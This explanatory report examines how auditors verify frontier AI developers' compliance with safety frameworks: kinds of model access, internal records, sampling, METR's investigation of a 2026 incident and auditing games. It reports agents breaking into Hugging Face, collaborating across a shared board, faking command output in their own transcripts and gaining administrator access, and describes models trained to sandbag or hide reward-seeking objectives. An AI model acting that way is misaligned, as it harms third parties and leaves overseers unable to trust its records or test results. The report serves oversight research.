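# Auditor access to internal records, staff, models and compute at AI developers

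## What a compliance auditor has to find out

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company tests its models for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. The dangers are mostly catastrophic, such as help with building chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or people losing control of an AI system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by May 2025.

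A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer did what its safety framework says. Outsiders can read the framework but have few ways to find out whether the company followed it. Homewood and colleagues point out that board members, senior managers and staff on other projects often cannot tell either. They prefer the word "review" for a check that a company volunteers for, and tend to keep "audit" for checks against legal duties. Here "audit" covers both, because the auditor needs much the same evidence in each case. When Homewood and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to commissioning such checks. Three US states have begun to lay a legal basis for third-party audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

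It is easy to confuse a compliance audit with a test of what a model can do, because most outside scrutiny of AI so far has consisted of such tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, separate evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. A capability test evaluates a model. A compliance audit verifies claims about a company's conduct, and the answers can come apart. A developer might skip every test it promised and release a model that turns out to be harmless; it would still have broken its framework. Another might keep a weak framework to the letter and release something dangerous. (Whether the framework is good enough is a further question, which Homewood and colleagues leave to a separate "adequacy review".)

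### Kinds of access

How much an auditor can verify depends on what the company lets it see. The usual terms for this access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI models and added the last term in the table.

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more |
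| Grey-box | Partial access beyond outputs, such as token probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text), raw chain of thought (the unedited text a model writes while reasoning) or limited fine-tuning (further training on data the auditor chooses) |
| White-box | Full access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its architecture |
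| Outside-the-box | Information about the model and the company: documentation, source code, training data, internal test results, records of decisions |

Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Outside-the-box access, such as access to company documents, is separate. Casper and colleagues tabulate which auditing techniques each kind of access permits. In their table, even full white-box access does not let an auditor assess the methods or data behind a model. Company documents, in turn, do not let an auditor query the model. The distinction matters for a compliance audit because an auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know who approved its release.

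Sources draw the borders between these terms differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places it under grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box. The category for source code also varies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes it in white-box access, but notes that training data is usually excluded. An auditor that reports "grey-box access" therefore tells the reader little unless it also lists what it could do. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the access and methods behind them.

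### One commitment, worked through

Take an invented commitment, of roughly the kind that safety frameworks contain. A developer promises that:

- (a) it will run a set list of danger tests every six months;
- (b) it will run them on a version of the model with refusals removed, and with enough effort to show the model's real ability;
- (c) a named officer will approve the model in writing after seeing the results;
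- (d) nobody in the company will use the model for its own work before that approval.

To check whether the company kept to its six-month testing schedule, the auditor needs the list of tests as it stood at the start of the period, the dated logs of each run, and some identification of the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) that the company tested. A dated summary report is weaker evidence, since someone could have written it after the fact. The auditor can compare the report with computing records, because a large batch of tests uses machine time and the company's systems log that use separately from whatever the safety team writes. If the report describes a full round of tests in March and the computing records for March show nothing of the sort, the auditor can ask the company why. An outsider can run the same tests on the public model, but this only produces current scores. If they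 match the scores the company published, those scores become more believable, but the company could still have run the tests only once, ten months ago.

The clause on refusals and effort contains two promises. A publicly released model refuses many dangerous requests, and filters around it block others, so an outside tester often cannot tell whether the model lacks a capability or the safeguards are hiding it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* makes this point about safeguards and adds that query limits may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. The auditor therefore needs the test logs, to see which version the company used, and access to that version, to check that it complies with dangerous requests. A version that does is called a helpful-only model.

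Effort is harder to judge. Testers can get much more out of a model by improving the prompts, giving it software tools, allowing it many attempts or fine-tuning it for the task. The auditor should see which of these the company tried, rerun a sample of the tests, and then try to raise the scores. If a week of the auditor's own work raises them a lot, the company's effort was probably too small. Raw chain of thought can help the auditor distinguish a true limit of ability from a refusal or a model doing worse than it could. Even so, deciding what counts as "enough effort" takes judgement. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning such vague commitments into controls, meaning specific measures that a reviewer can mark as in place or missing. For the invented clause, a control might set a minimum number of attempts per task and a list of tools. Without such controls, the company and the auditor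 could look at the same logs and disagree in good faith about whether the effort was enough.

Queries to the public model can only provide evidence against the company on this clause. If the public model readily does something that the company reported it could not do, the auditor has reason to doubt the company's tests. This doesn't prove a breach, because the company may have updated the model since, or the auditor may have found a technique that nobody knew when the company ran its tests. Brundage and colleagues note that even with the same checkpoint, behaviour can change when a company alters the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), a filter or the set of tools the model can use.

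To verify the officer's approval, the auditor needs the signed approval, the version of the results that went to the officer, and the related emails or request tickets. The auditor then checks whether the tests finished and the results reached the officer before the officer signed. The signature doesn't show whether the officer read the results, so the auditor has to interview the officer and whoever prepared the results. Interviews are weaker evidence than logs, and Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may withhold information for fear of retaliation, of breaching a confidentiality agreement or of losing pay that depends on a launch. Querying the model, whether a public or internal version, can't help the auditor verify compliance with this clause.

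The ban on early internal use is the hardest of the four to verify, because the auditor has to confirm that something did not happen. Useful evidence would include records of who had permission to run the model, logs of its use in internal tools, computing records, and interviews with engineers who might have wanted to use it early. But an empty log is useful evidence only if the auditor has reason to think the log is complete. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system and run. Developers keep many models at once, including intermediate checkpoints, research models, builds for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could reach a correct finding about the flagship product and still miss a checkpoint that half the engineering staff had been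 using for months. The clause also has to define "internal use" before anyone can audit it, because the danger tests are themselves a kind of internal use.

Black-box access is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that it should be the minimum in any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and its results are faithful to how that system behaves in practice. If the developer had promised that its public product would refuse a certain list of requests, querying the product would be the natural way to check, though the results might hold only for that day. But the invented commitment concerns what people inside the company did and when, which a model's answers don't record.

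### What reviewers should see

Homewood and colleagues sort the sources a reviewer could use into four tiers and rate each source for confidentiality. Structural sources describe how the company intends to govern itself, and include organisation charts, board minutes, public statements, interviews with senior executives, and signed statements from management. Procedural sources cover how it carries out those intentions, and include process documents, internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. Operational sources bring the reviewer close to daily work, and include staff interviews, message threads, meetings the reviewer sits in on, and walkthroughs of one workflow from beginning to end. Technical sources include test results, system logs, monitoring tools, details of the model's architecture and training, and the reviewer's own tests.

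Homewood and colleagues then describe three packages that a company might offer. The "minimalist" package has structural sources only. For the invented commitment, the reviewer would learn from it that the named officer exists and that management has signed a statement that the tests took place. Homewood and colleagues concede that such a review gives limited assurance of actual compliance, which seems right, since the signed statement mostly repeats the company's promise. The "more ambitious" package adds procedural sources and staff interviews, which should be enough to reconstruct the officer's approval and would include dated reports on the tests. To check the clauses on effort and on internal use, the reviewer needs to see the raw test results and system logs and to rerun tests, which is possible only with the "comprehensive" package, which has all four tiers.

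Homewood and colleagues generally rate stronger evidence as more confidential, so the evidence a company can share most comfortably tends to be the least conclusive. They rate organisation charts and signed statements low for confidentiality, approval emails medium, and test results, system logs and reviewer testing high. Some ratings seem inconsistent, since an internal report on the results of an experiment rates low while the results of a model evaluation rate high. They drew on auditing practice in industries such as finance and cybersecurity for the scheme, and did not test it at an AI developer.

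### What auditors had received by January 2026

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of practice up to the start of 2026. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how far a sceptical outsider can rely on them. At the first level, an auditor works for a few weeks or months, mostly with black-box access plus some additions such as chain of thought, and largely takes the company's statements at face value. At the second, which takes months at least, the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's own tests, reads its decision records and interviews staff in several departments. In one of their example conclusions for this level, the auditor has reproduced the internal tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure, which would nearly settle whether it complied with the invented clauses on testing and approval. The second level still cannot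 detect undisclosed systems or sustained concealment, so it could miss a determined breach of the ban on internal use. Detecting these would require the third level, at which the auditor has white-box access, monitors the company continuously for years and has authority to examine any part of it. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

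Actual practice was at or below the first level. Most outside evaluators had black-box access through an API, the interface by which software sends queries to a model. A few had more, including the US and UK government institutes that test AI models and two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, these deeper engagements had involved testing through an API, a limited amount of non-public documentation, access to chain of thought, one staff interview, helpful-only versions of models, and private attestations, in which the company formally states to the auditor that a given fact is true. Evaluators usually received the chain of thought as a fixed set of examples, without the reasoning behind each of their own queries. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of a company's internal processes, as opposed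 to its technical systems.

The phrase "to our knowledge" matters because there may have been deeper access that nobody disclosed. Companies and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and Google DeepMind, for example, often mentioned outside assessors without naming them. But several of the paper's contributors worked at METR and Apollo Research and were well placed to know. They also had an interest in getting more access, so they had reason to stress how little there had been.

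With this access, an auditor could have begun checking the clause about refusals and effort by trying the helpful-only model. To check the six-month schedule, the officer's approval and the ban on internal use, it would have had to rely on documents the company selected, perhaps one conversation, and the company's assurances. Developers widened access later in 2026, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* document.

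## Internal records: decision logs, test results and incident files

To learn who approved a release and on what evidence, an auditor has to read the company's own files and then decide how far to trust them. Employees wrote most of those files without an auditor in mind, which is partly why they are useful. For example, an engineer who opens a ticket about a broken test usually just wants someone to fix it.

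In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) adopt the four classes of information that Homewood and colleagues proposed and ask what an auditor loses when a company withholds each one. They focus on internal audit, an office within the company that checks its controls and reports to the board. Professional standards give such an office unrestricted access. An outside auditor usually starts with much less access but needs the same evidence to support the same conclusion.

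| Class | Examples | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | A sound plan for the audit, and knowledge of who answers for what |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | The ability to judge whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records, internal communications | The ability to test whether controls work in practice |
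| Technical | Test results, system logs, infrastructure details, model weights | Any assurance about the model itself, and much of the assurance about the systems around it |

An auditor can use policies and procedures (the first two rows) to judge whether a sign-off rule makes sense, but needs operational or technical evidence (the last two rows) to find out whether anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues give two examples from outside AI. Equifax, the credit agency, had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017, but attackers still got in through known vulnerabilities that the company had not patched. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of the actual work found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

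Procedural documents can still support a narrower but useful review. METR examined OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could fine-tune its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous capabilities, and Gomez and colleagues note that METR could make recommendations from the documentation alone. Such a review can find flaws in the method, but it can't confirm that staff ran the tests as described. Where a company withholds too much, Gomez and colleagues think the auditor should offer only "limited assurance", the weaker of two standard grades of audit conclusion, and explain how the gaps affect its findings.

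### What each kind of record can prove

Approval and decision logs record who decided, when, and about which checkpoint. They are good evidence that a step in the procedure took place, but not that anyone thought carefully about it. They can also mislead, for example when someone fills in the entry a week late, the approval refers to an earlier checkpoint, or the officer approves "subject to" a fix that nobody then makes. Board minutes have a similar weakness, because whoever writes them leaves out most of the discussion. The auditor can compare the approval with the file's edit history and with the deployment log. If a model began serving users on Tuesday and the approval dates from Thursday, the company needs to explain the discrepancy. The auditor should also look for refusals and delays. A log with 200 approvals and no refusals might mean that teams fix problems before they ask for approval,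 or that approval is a formality, and the auditor would have to read some of the underlying discussion to tell which.

Internal test results show what a model scored under a particular setup, but not why. To explain the score, the auditor needs the raw transcripts, which record step by step what the model wrote and did during each test. Refusals, a broken software tool or too short a time limit can lower the score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Because a low score on such a test is convenient for the developer, an auditor should ask for every run that staff started, including the ones they abandoned or excluded, and compare that count with the number of runs reported.

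Errors in test results need not favour the company, and a reader with only the headline results may have no reason to ask about them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. One of the tests behind the argument measured whether the model could carry out a hidden side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught. Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan of its training environments for incentives towards power-seeking had failed to run on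 4% of them. Anthropic's staff then did a basic check of the unscanned environments by hand, which removed much of METR's concern.

Monitoring and incident records are hardest to interpret when they show no incidents. An incident file shows that the company noticed something, and it usually lets the auditor reconstruct what staff did next and how long they took. An empty file could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, so that a claim of "not finding any concerning incidents" would carry more weight. It also suggested testing the company's monitors on already identified incidents or on models deliberately trained to misbehave. If the monitors catch most of these cases, an empty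 file is better evidence that nothing went wrong. Security tickets and outage reports are worth reading too, since staff may have recorded a safety incident under another name.

Deployment logs record which checkpoint ran where, for whom and with which filters switched on. But a log covers only the systems connected to it, and a research cluster may keep separate logs or none. A label such as "latest" can refer to different checkpoints in different weeks, and companies also delete old logs to save space. Auditors can check deployment logs against records of computing use and access permissions. They can also send the model a few queries at known times and then look for them in the log, which is incomplete if any are missing.

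Of a company's internal records, messages best show what people knew at the time. If an engineer warned two days before a launch that a test had been broken for a month, that message would change how an auditor reads the approval that followed. But people joke, exaggerate and argue for positions they later drop, and they settle many things in meetings that leave no messages. The auditor therefore needs to read the whole thread and preferably interview the people in it. If the company picks the search terms, it also controls which messages the auditor sees. Evaluators in the 2026 pilots had no access to internal messaging.

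### Finding out what is missing

All of this assumes that the auditor gets the relevant records. If the company chooses which records the auditor sees, the auditor can assess them well and still reach wrong conclusions about the company.

Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year, and ten of them lack a required sign-off. The auditor draws 25 decisions at random. To get the chance that it misses all ten, divide the number of ways to choose 25 from the 190 good decisions by the number of ways to choose 25 from all 200:

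C(190, 25) / C(200, 25) ≈ 0.25

So the auditor has about a 75% chance of finding at least one missing sign-off. If it draws 50 decisions, the chance rises to about 95%. Rarer failures are much harder to catch. If only two of the 200 decisions lacked a sign-off, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 23% of the time. A clean sample of 25 is therefore weak evidence against a handful of missing sign-offs but decent evidence against widespread failure, because the auditor would have less than a 5% chance of drawing a clean sample if 22 or more were missing.

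If the company picks the 25 decisions, the calculation no longer applies. The company has 190 good files to choose from, so the auditor may well find nothing. This can happen even if the company is honest, because staff who have to produce "some typical approvals" at short notice will probably choose the tidy ones.

Random sampling also fails when the list is incomplete. If the ten bad decisions never got into the approval system, the auditor could read all of the other 190 without finding a problem. It has to start from a different record. For example, it might take 25 launches from the deployment logs, which someone else keeps for another purpose, and ask for the approval behind each, which would expose any launch that lacks one. Gaps in ticket numbers can also help identify missing records, as can staff who know which records ought to exist. These checks can't prove that a list is complete,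 but a company that wanted to hide a decision would have to alter several sets of records consistently.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on a shared board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail which records the outside investigators received, and when.

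The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators' scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the fixes it planned. None of the questions covered whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework, so this was not a compliance audit, though auditors checking compliance would face many of the same difficulties with records.

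The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, but did not receive the full set of 1.2 million board entries until late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, and offered to continue without them if the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. It also invited them back for two more days, on 5 and 6 August.

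During the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much their transcripts left out. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the agent behind only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The transcripts had been selected by searching for signs of specific steps in the intrusion, a method that sounds reasonable but missed most of the activity.

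OpenAI invited the investigators back again for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts. This time the selection included every agent whose transcript contained a trace of the main message board during the incident. The investigators repeated the check and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and the responsible agent for six more. They estimated that they now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

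The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on this last visit that agents had faked the output of some commands in their own transcripts. They found clear cases in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small experiments, and could not rule out subtler ones. This matters for any auditor that relies on transcripts, because the agents could alter the record of their own actions. Before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

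There were other gaps in the investigators' access. On 6 July, before the main incident, OpenAI had replaced the system on which agents had been leaving messages, and it attested that this erased the earlier ones. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model, so they could not put it back into a similar situation and see what it did. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

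The three investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Talking in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers helped the investigators work out how OpenAI had put the datasets together.

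OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the published report to thirty quotations from raw chain of thought, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators stated that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

The investigators called OpenAI's staff forthcoming, thought the broader datasets had greatly strengthened the report, and wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with the companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This is a reason to discount their praise a little. They wrote that these concerns had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but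 that they stood by their substantive claims.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) are more critical in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, citing the three researchers, the six days, the seven questions, the missing model and OpenAI's power to redact as signs that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have. Both views seem fair. OpenAI shared much more than it had first planned to, and it helped to show that its original selection was inadequate. But the investigators got the fuller records because OpenAI chose to invite them back. If it had stopped after the second visit, they would have published findings based on less than a third of the relevant activity. METR had said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

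### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic wrote reports arguing that the risk from its models was low, and METR reviewed the arguments and the evidence for them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published it with an internal review and METR's review.

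| Review | Unredacted or additional material that METR saw |
|---|---|
| October 2025: pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report; an unredacted draft of the internal review; sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment; the internal evidence for Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold; answers to a checklist and to follow-up questions |
| March 2026: report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version; a draft of the internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions |
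| May 2026: the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | The nonpublic material from the March review, among other evidence |

The evidence for the autonomy ruling is closest to what a compliance auditor would want, since it underlies a decision that the framework required. Most of the rest consists of Anthropic's arguments and its answers to questions. Unlike a pile of transcripts, a written argument shows the reviewer which facts the conclusion depends on, so the reviewer can question them, but the company chooses the evidence.

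In the October 2025 review, METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to reconsider one of its answers. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions, for example, could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and then revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and METR could not have discovered it from the report alone.

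METR had less success checking the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By publication METR had interviewed one, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into training the models, although it relied on those estimates to judge how far the models' capabilities might have advanced.

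Private answers from Anthropic also changed METR's published verdicts. In its March 2026 review, METR downgraded one criticism from "significant" to "minor" and withdrew another after receiving information that is not in the risk report. Readers can see these changes but can't check whether the information justified them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR likewise tries to mark where nonpublic evidence informed its conclusions. METR did write in March that the redacted passages had not greatly influenced its view.

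All three reviews evaluate whether Anthropic's risk assessment is convincing, not whether the company followed its framework. METR came closest to checking compliance in October 2025, when it asked whether any whistleblowing had occurred in connection with the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy relating to sabotage risks. To test that reply, an auditor would need the company's file of staff complaints and some reason to think that employees with complaints would have filed them.

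## Model access beyond sending queries

A company's records show an auditor what the company's own tests found, but the auditor has to examine the model to learn whether those findings were right. Developers can offer access ranging from an ordinary customer account to the full model weights, and each increase in access lets the auditor run additional tests.

### From the public model to the weights

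An auditor with access only to the public model can check a developer's promises about the finished product, such as that it refuses to help make nerve agents. The auditor asks for that help, rewords the requests, tries known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and counts how often the model gives a useful answer. The product is already on sale by then, so the result can't inform the decision to release it.

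Access to an unreleased model lets the auditor run the same tests while a bad result could still delay the launch. It is also relevant to promises about internal use, because staff may use a model well before customers do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that a model can change significantly in the last weeks before release, so the auditor should record which checkpoint it tested and ask what changed afterwards.

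Testing a helpful-only model shows more reliably whether a model has reached a framework's danger threshold, because refusals don't hide what it can do. If the company also lets the auditor switch the filters on and off, the auditor can send the same dangerous requests to the helpful-only model, the normal model without filters, and the full product. The differences show how much protection the trained refusals and the filters each provide. If a company claims that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, this comparison would show whether that result depends on a single filter.

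Raw chain of thought can help explain a low test score. It is also relevant to claims that a model does not deceive its developers, or that the company could catch misbehaviour by monitoring the model's reasoning. All of these uses depend on the written reasoning matching what the model is actually doing. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to be faithful.

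Token probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who can only read answers would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, since

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

For a claim such as "the model refuses 99.9% of these requests", an auditor who can see the probability of each possible next token could get the figure from a single query. This shortcut works best for short answers, because a long harmful answer can be worded in countless ways. It works less well for models that reason before answering, since the probability of the answer may differ from one chain of thought to the next.

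Fine-tuning lets the auditor look for capabilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety measures by training it on a small number of harmful examples. If a developer claims to have removed a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the auditor can briefly train the model on related material and see whether the knowledge comes back. Such tests matter most where customers can fine-tune the model themselves, or where the framework covers theft of the weights.

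With activations and weights, the auditor can look for properties that don't appear in the model's output. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a property such as dishonesty from a model's activations. Another is the gradient, which shows how a small change to an input or an internal value would change the output. Researchers use gradients to search for inputs that break the safeguards. These tools are relevant to some of the hardest claims to verify, such as that a model has no hidden objective or isn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests).

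An auditor with access to training checkpoints can run the same test on copies of the model from several points in training and see when a capability appeared. This helps it check a developer's promise to test at set intervals. It can also find out whether a result from an early copy still holds for the released model. Querying an old checkpoint takes no deeper technical access than querying a new one, so *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists checkpoints under black-box access, along with helpful-only models and raw chain of thought. Black-box access in this sense lets an auditor do far more than a customer can.

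### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues made the case for deeper access in 2024, and later proposals build on it. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had until then relied on black-box access and a few documents. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

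1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries can show that a failure exists, but they can't show that none does.
2. The results depend on which inputs the auditor picks. A developer that knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.
3. An auditor that sees only outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately, so it learns little about why the system failed or how to repair it.
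4. White-box methods narrow these gaps. Gradients help find failures that ordinary searches miss, fine-tuning exposes dormant capabilities, and interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings, can provide evidence that a problem is absent.
5. Documents, code and data help the auditor decide where to look, and let it trace a fault to the decision that caused it.
6. Technical, physical and legal safeguards can bring the risk of leaks down to about the level that companies already accept from their own employees.

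Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit meant to provide a high level of scrutiny needs white-box and outside-the-box access.

A model can give ten thousand harmless answers and still have a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Looking inside the model doesn't prove that it has no backdoor either, so the argument for white-box access depends on how well white-box methods work in practice.

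In 2024 the evidence for using gradient-based attacks to test language models was uneven. These attacks dominate research on attacking image-recognition models, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly. They are harder to apply to text because it consists of separate tokens. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand produce some of the most effective attacks on language models, but argue that gradient searches find different failures, often triggered by strings of gibberish that no person would think to try.

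Their main example for interpretability concerns a model that panders to its users' politics. With queries, an auditor can collect conversations and look for slanted answers. With access to the model's activations, it could also train a classifier on them to tell whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal. If this proved impossible, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model probably registers something so basic about a conversation whether or not it panders, so the classifier would succeed without showing whether the model panders. A classifier could also fail because the auditor built it badly.

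Much of the case for access beyond queries rests on fine-tuning. Companies can offer fine-tuning through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers, so someone could accept most of the argument without asking for the weights.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure how well the auditors did.

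Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting their errors, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. The team that failed had only API access. This fits the argument for deeper access, but it is one game in which one team failed. That team also lacked the training data, which the others could search, so we can't tell from this game how much access to the weights themselves contributed.

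*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the organisers could use to confirm that the models had the missing ability. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging. From the start, it had the models' weights and, for comparison, a small model that it knew to be benign.

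In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, but the rules barred it from training the models. It judged only one of the five correctly. It rated all three benign models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (The team probably overstated its confidence, because it could only win by giving firm answers.)

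Transcripts and prompts misled the blue team. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a much smaller model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes, and its written reasoning didn't reveal the imitation. Changing the prompt raised Cedar's scores less than those of some benign models. Probes worked better, giving clearly and consistently higher deception readings for Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also raised the readings, and the blue team was too unsure of what the probes were measuring to rely on them. The team had enough access to find good evidence against Cedar, and found it, but couldn't tell that the evidence was good.

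In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and then ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly concluded that it was sandbagging. The team also cleared a benign model it had suspected, but it now wrongly cleared Oak as well, leaving it with two correct verdicts out of five. Oak sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before it could train on those. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one worked example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

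The type of training mattered a great deal. When the blue team trained the models to comply with harmful requests, no model's scores improved. A helpful-only model might therefore still hide some of its ability, even though it no longer refuses. Training Oak on other kinds of test didn't reveal its hacking ability either, so an auditor may need a worked example for every capability a framework covers.

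Fine-tuning also raised one benign model's score on a science test by 10 points, and the blue team continued to suspect it. A higher score after fine-tuning can mean that the model was hiding its ability, that the first test was poor, or that the model learned something new. This ambiguity may matter less in a compliance audit than it did in the game. If a developer promised tests that bring out a model's full ability, and a single example raises the score by 35 points, the auditor has good reason to question the developer's tests whatever the cause. The auditor should still be careful about the size of the gap, since Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points.

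Taylor and colleagues warn that they used only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. They also directly trained the sandbagging models to underperform. A model that chose when to underperform without being trained to do so might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might resist fine-tuning better than Cedar did.

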